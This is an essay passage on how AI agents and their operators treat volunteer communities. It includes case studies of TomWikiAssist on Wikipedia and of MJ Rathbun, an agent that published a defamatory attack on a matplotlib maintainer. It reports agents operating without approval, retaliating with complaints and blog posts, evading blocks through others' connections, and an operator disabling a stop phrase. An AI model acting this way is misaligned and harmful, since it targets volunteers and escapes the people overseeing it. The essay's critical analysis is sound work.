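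Operators who benefit from a community should contribute to its upkeep. They can pay for hosting, or have the agent do dull work that the maintainers have asked for, such as finding dead links or checking whether old bug reports still apply. Giving money has risks, because a company that pays most of a project's costs may end up influencing its decisions, and payment can change why people contribute. Taposhi and colleagues cite Titmuss, who compared blood donation in Britain and the United States and found that paying for blood gave a worse and more wasteful supply than relying on volunteers. Paying for servers or a part-time administrator seems safer than paying members for each answer. A hobbyist with no money to spare can do an hour of reviewing instead.

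An operator should claim credit only for their own part in an agent's work. If an agent repairs 5,000 links overnight, its operator hasn't done 5,000 favours and shouldn't ask for priority when they need help themselves. The objection is that readers care about working links rather than effort, and that honest operators already lose some trust by disclosing their agents. A community can still thank the operator by name and give their questions the same attention as any other member's.

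## Correction and exclusion: how an agent should respond

Even a considerate operator's agent will eventually do something that a volunteer undoes. Volunteers have time to check work after it appears because most people don't repeat a mistake that someone has pointed out. Suppose a correction takes five minutes. If contributors ignore one correction in ten, a volunteer has to correct each mistake 1.1 times on average, which takes less than six minutes. If they ignore nine in ten, the average rises to ten corrections, or 50 minutes.

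Corrections also teach people the rules. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* that norms settle through public exchanges in which someone objects, the person challenged answers, and other members see how it ends. A newcomer who has never read the guideline on sources can learn it by watching an editor reject someone else's source.

Suppose an agent changes a bridge's opening year from 1874 to 1847, and an editor changes it back, saying the cited book gives 1874. If the agent rereads the book and finds that the editor is right, it can repair its work by checking the other dates it took from there. If the book does say 1847, the agent can explain its edit by giving the page number. If the editor still disagrees, someone can appeal by asking uninvolved editors to decide on the site's disputes page. The agent could also take the dispute elsewhere, for example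 by writing a blog post about the editor. The first three responses leave the decision with the community, but a blog post puts pressure on one volunteer, often from readers who haven't looked at the edit.

### TomWikiAssist and its complaint

TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026. It ran on Anthropic's model Claude through OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. According to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), its operator had told it to contribute to articles it found interesting. The agent wrote new articles on two ideas from AI safety research and on Long Bets, a site for public wagers about the future. According to The Wikipedian, the Long Bets article was good enough to pass a casual review but not an expert's.

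On 6 March, volunteers who check new pages flagged the agent's writing as AI-generated. When an editor asked, the agent immediately admitted that it was an AI, ForkLog reports. According to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026), it also admitted that it had not applied for the approval Wikipedia requires of bots. It added a notice to its user page saying that an AI agent ran the account and took responsibility for checking its facts and sources. Ilyas Lebleu blocked the account as an unapproved bot. Later that month, the community adopted Lebleu's stricter rule on AI text.

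Blocked accounts can normally still write on their own talk page. Less than a week later, Lebleu asked on the agent's talk page what it was for, and whether its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia or it had decided to on its own. The agent answered that its operator had set a general direction, that it had picked the articles itself, and that nobody had reviewed the edits before they went live. It also gave its operator's full name. The Wikipedian says nobody had asked for the name, but the agent says editors had asked who ran it.

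Accounts also differ on whether an editor managed to halt the agent with a trigger phrase, a string of characters meant to make Claude models stop responding. The agent wrote that an editor had posted the phrase twice without effect. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) also says it didn't work. The Wikipedian reports that the agent fell silent after the first attempt and ignored the second, and that the editor later found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in between. This version is the most detailed and would explain both the silence and the later failure, though an agent can fall silent for other reasons. If it is right, the operator was paying enough attention to get the agent running again but left it to answer the editors.

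After the second attempt, the agent posted what amounted to a formal complaint on its talk page. It argued that the editor had been uncivil by calling it a "clanker", a slang insult for robots, and that the trigger phrase was harassment. It also called the requests for its operator's identity a personal attack on a private individual, although it had supplied the name itself. Because the block kept it from posting the complaint on the relevant noticeboard, it asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing it. Administrators then removed its access to the talk page.

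The agent moved to a blog and to Moltbook, where it warned other agents about the trigger phrase. In *The Interrogation*, TomWikiAssist (2026) accepted the block as "fair" but objected that editors had asked about the agent and hardly mentioned its edits. The post does not mention the complaint. Elsewhere on the blog, the agent claimed to have been editing for weeks before anyone flagged it, which is hard to reconcile with an account that started in the first week of March.

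Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, is chief technology officer of Covexent, a financial software company. Jacobs told 404 Media that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that the block was an overreaction. He also said that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. The posts are therefore poor evidence of what an agent does when left alone after a ban, though they are better evidence about operators. The agent had admitted to one fault, its lack of approval. Writing a blog post about the editors did nothing to fix that, and only Jacobs could fix it, by applying for approval.

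Some editors wondered whether a person was pretending to be an agent. One replied that it made no practical difference, since volunteers would have to deal with either in the same way. Later in March they reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and routed its edits through other people's home internet connections. It stopped without arguing, and an administrator blocked it. This took up far less of people's time than TomWikiAssist's talk page, though evading detection was worse than anything TomWikiAssist did before its block.

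### An attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun sent the project a small change to speed up one operation. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. He had found and measured the speed-up himself, and the maintainers had set the task aside for beginners. The project also required that a person understand any new code. Shambaugh describes closing the request as routine in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

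The agent looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice. The post argued that he had got his own 25% speed-up accepted but refused a 36% one because he felt threatened by AI. Shambaugh says it also presented invented details as fact. The agent then linked to the post from the closed request. In *Two Hours of War*, Rathbun (2026) called all this a "counterattack" and listed an appeal to the other maintainers only as something to consider later, if the "gatekeeping" continued.

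An appeal might have ended the matter quickly, because the maintainers later decided that the speed-up depended too much on the particular machine to be worth having. A reader of Shambaugh's blog replied that a human beginner would then have wasted their time too, and that rejecting the code on technical grounds would have avoided the row. That is a fair criticism of how the project chose the task, but the agent could have made it in a comment. Shambaugh told the agent that asking for an explanation would have been the right first step. He added that such a personal attack would normally lead to an immediate ban, but he held off because the situation was so new.

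The agent apologised in the thread and in another post, but it left the attack online and kept sending code to other projects. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. His estimate is informal, but it suggests that a volunteer can't count on readers to check such a post before believing it.

The operator later came forward anonymously, in an account that Shambaugh published, and called the project a kind of social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and to blog often so that the operator could read about its work instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the angry reaction to its post, the operator told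 it to act more professionally. The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

A file describing the agent's personality called it a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction at 75%, that the operator directed or approved it at 20%, and that a person only pretended to be an agent at 5%. The agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. It also produced long posts faster than a person could have researched them. But nobody can check an anonymous operator's story. The odds are one person's estimates, and he was the target, but the evidence he gives is fairly good.

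In a comment that Shambaugh quotes, the agent disputed that its operator was responsible. It argued that a boss can retrain or dismiss an employee, but an operator can only add a note to an agent's instructions. This is wrong, because an operator can also switch the agent off or take away its ability to publish. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and activity on its GitHub account stopped.

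Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now forbids agents to interact with the project directly, even by commenting. It also warns that the maintainers may ban people who harm the project through irresponsible use of AI, or report them to GitHub.

### Do agents come back when someone objects?

Both of these agents saw the objections and answered at length, but agents on Moltbook hardly ever answer. Zhang and colleagues collected about 7.9 million posts and 10.7 million comments from the site, dated 28 January to 17 February 2026. They compared five Moltbook communities with Reddit forums on similar subjects, such as philosophy and building computers. They used Reddit comments from 2018 to 2021 so that few would come from language models.

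They defined a challenge as a reply that disputes a comment's accuracy, evidence, meaning or tone, and found challenges by searching for phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong". They then checked what followed. They counted a clarification, a correction, an apology with a change, or supporting evidence as a repair. For the last row of the table, a language model judged whether the challenged author had come back and made a real repair.

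| What followed a challenge | Reddit | Moltbook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone replied to it | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| The challenged author came back | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| The exchange went on for several turns | 38.5% | 0.09% |
| The author came back and repaired the claim | 34.4% | 0.4% |

The 0.4% is four cases out of 1,005. The phrase search was also much less accurate on Moltbook, where only 22% of the challenges it found were real, compared with 66% on Reddit. Correcting for this cuts the gap in replies from about 33-fold to about 11-fold. The gap also remained large when Zhang and colleagues looked only at each Reddit forum's first six months, so Moltbook's newness doesn't explain it.

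Agents in the Moltbook communities rarely continued an exchange, whether or not it involved a challenge. Only about 6% of their comments replied to another comment, compared with 66% on Reddit, and hardly any of the agents' replies led to a further exchange. The few authors who did return often made a real repair.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models could repair a claim if the software around them made it easier. They gave four models the same challenges and varied whether the model could see the text of the challenge, received a notification, and could take more than one turn. Across 48,000 responses, seeing the text generally mattered most. GPT-5.4 used the language of repair 40.9% of the time when it saw the challenge and 7.8% when it saw no text. When it saw a harmless comment on the same topic, the rate was 7.3%, so the model was responding to the disagreement. Notifications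 had a smaller effect and slightly reduced repairs in one model.

Before it edits a wiki again, an agent should read the messages on its talk page and any notes editors left when they undid its changes. Otherwise it may repeat a mistake that several people have already explained.

The study covers three weeks on one site, where little depended on whether a claim was right. It also measures what agents wrote, not whether anyone fixed the mistake. On a wiki, an agent that writes "you're right, sorry" hasn't repaired anything until someone corrects the article. Similarly, MJ Rathbun's apology would have counted for more if the attack had been taken down.

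### Who should be able to appeal?

In its post, TomWikiAssist makes a reasonable point about standing, meaning who is entitled to bring an appeal. Wikipedia's procedures assume somebody who can be reasoned with and who remains the same party from week to week. The agent described itself as not quite a bot or a person, and therefore outside any role the rules were written for.

Letting agents appeal can help a community even if agents have no rights. If a moderator wrongly blocks an agent that was repairing dead links, the remaining links stay broken for readers. The agent can produce a log of its actions within a minute, while its operator may be asleep. Communities can also use appeals to find out where their moderators make mistakes, and whether a block was a mistake doesn't depend on who points it out.

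The case against letting agents write their own appeals is mostly about volunteers' time. Say moderators block 100 agents, five of them by mistake, and reviewing an appeal takes 15 minutes. Appealing takes an agent almost no effort, so all 100 do it, and volunteers spend 25 hours finding five mistakes. If operators had to write the appeals themselves, perhaps 20 would bother, including four of the five with a good case. Volunteers would then spend five hours finding four mistakes, or 75 minutes on each instead of five hours. One useful agent would stay blocked because its operator didn't care enough to write, which seems an acceptable loss.

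Whoever decides an appeal also has to judge whether the problem will happen again, and an agent is badly placed to promise that it won't. According to its personality file, MJ Rathbun started every session fresh and its files were its memory. A promise lasts only as long as the file that holds it, and the operator can delete the file or change the model. The operator is also the one who can limit what the agent can do.

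Some projects already want people to speak for themselves. The *AI Policy* of NumPy, another widely used Python library, tells contributors not to let AI speak for them to developers, except to translate or fix grammar. It adds that developers who want to talk to a chatbot can do so on their own.

A rule that only people may appeal could harm people whom moderators have mistaken for agents. If moderators reject every appeal that sounds like a language model, they will reject some from these people, who most need to appeal. So moderators should accept an appellant's word that they are a person and judge the appeal on its content. Some operators will have their agents claim to be people, but a false statement in an appeal gives moderators a good reason to make the ban permanent.

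On balance, the operator should make the appeal, and only once. The agent can gather the evidence. It can also answer a volunteer who asks it a direct question, as TomWikiAssist did when Lebleu asked who had decided on the edits. It shouldn't open new complaints or reply to every message in the discussion, because each reply gives volunteers more to read.

### Civility towards agents, and their operators' privacy

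There are good reasons to be polite to an agent, even though nobody has shown that an insult harms one. The account may turn out to belong to a person, and newcomers who read the page will learn from it how members treat each other. Shambaugh's reply to the agent was patient and explained the project's reasons in detail. He wrote it mostly for other agents that might read the page later, but human contributors could learn from it too. Still, it would be odd to discipline a tired volunteer for being rude to a program that was breaking the rules. A community can have a general rule of courtesy for its members without letting agents bring complaints under it.

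The trigger phrase is harder to judge. An editor facing an agent that won't stop may have no other way to halt it until an administrator arrives, and a phrase on a talk page does no lasting damage. But the phrase adds very little once the account is blocked, and it may also halt other assistants built on the same model, including one that a blind editor uses to read the page. The Wikipedian's account also suggests that an operator can disable the phrase, whereas a block works whatever software the agent runs on.

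Volunteers need someone to answer for an agent, but they rarely need to know where that person works. According to TomWikiAssist, one editor asked it to identify Jacobs's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts, then emailed to ask whether Jacobs was there. Wikipedia has a strict rule against revealing editors' identities, and the agent's own disclosure made that rule awkward to apply. The name might also have been wrong, and a stranger would then have been blamed. Editors could have asked the operator to reply on the talk page under any name and kept the agent blocked until someone did.

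Shambaugh took roughly this approach. He invited the operator to write to him anonymously, and when he found clues to the person's location, he kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt. He also wants rules that would make agents traceable to their operators. These positions are compatible if platforms keep operators' identifying details private.

Operators can protect themselves by keeping their personal details out of an agent's reach. MJ Rathbun's operator did this by running the agent on an isolated system with separate accounts, but let it search for information about a stranger and publish the results without review.

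### Stopping, answering and repairing

These cases suggest a few norms, nearly all of which the operator has to arrange before the agent starts.

An agent should stop when a moderator tells it to, and pause when any established member objects. The pause should cover all similar work, since an agent that misread one source may have misread others. A troll could abuse this by objecting to everything a useful agent does, but the work is usually delayed by only a day while the operator looks into it, and moderators can tell the agent to ignore that member. For urgent work, such as removing vandalism, the community can name in advance the people whose objections count.

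After a ban, neither the agent nor its operator should come back under another account. A ban barely deters an operator with spare accounts, so communities must partly rely on operators to follow this norm. Restoring what volunteers have removed, as OpenAI's agents did on DseWiki, is a lesser form of the same offence. An operator who has fixed the problem can ask openly to return and include the old account's record with the request.

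Agents should not publish anything about a named volunteer. Volunteers do sometimes abuse their power, and people, including those who run agents, are entitled to say so in public. An operator who thinks a moderator was unfair can write the post, check the facts and sign it, under their own name or a long-standing pseudonym. The rule needs particular care when an operator has told an agent to blog about its work, as MJ Rathbun's operator had, because a rejected contribution is part of that work and will probably end up on the blog. The simplest safeguard is to hold every post until a person has read it.

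A person should answer complaints within a day or two, and the agent should stay paused until they do. The instruction "You respond, dont ask me" is close to the opposite. Shambaugh's story also shows how much difference a responsible person can make. The news site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article that included quotations an AI had made up and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and its reporter apologised and took responsibility, so readers knew whom to blame and could see that person respond.

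Finally, the operator should repair the damage, or make it easy for volunteers to do so. On a wiki, that means giving editors a complete list of the agent's changes, with the source for each and a note of any the operator now doubts. If an editor needs five minutes to find and check each of an agent's 200 edits, the full review takes nearly 17 hours. A list that cuts this to one minute per edit saves more than 13 hours. A blocked agent can't fix its own edits, so the operator may have to offer the list by email and accept the editors' decision if they would rather delete everything. If the agent has published something false about a person, the operator should take it down and put a correction at the same web address, where people who follow old links will find it.
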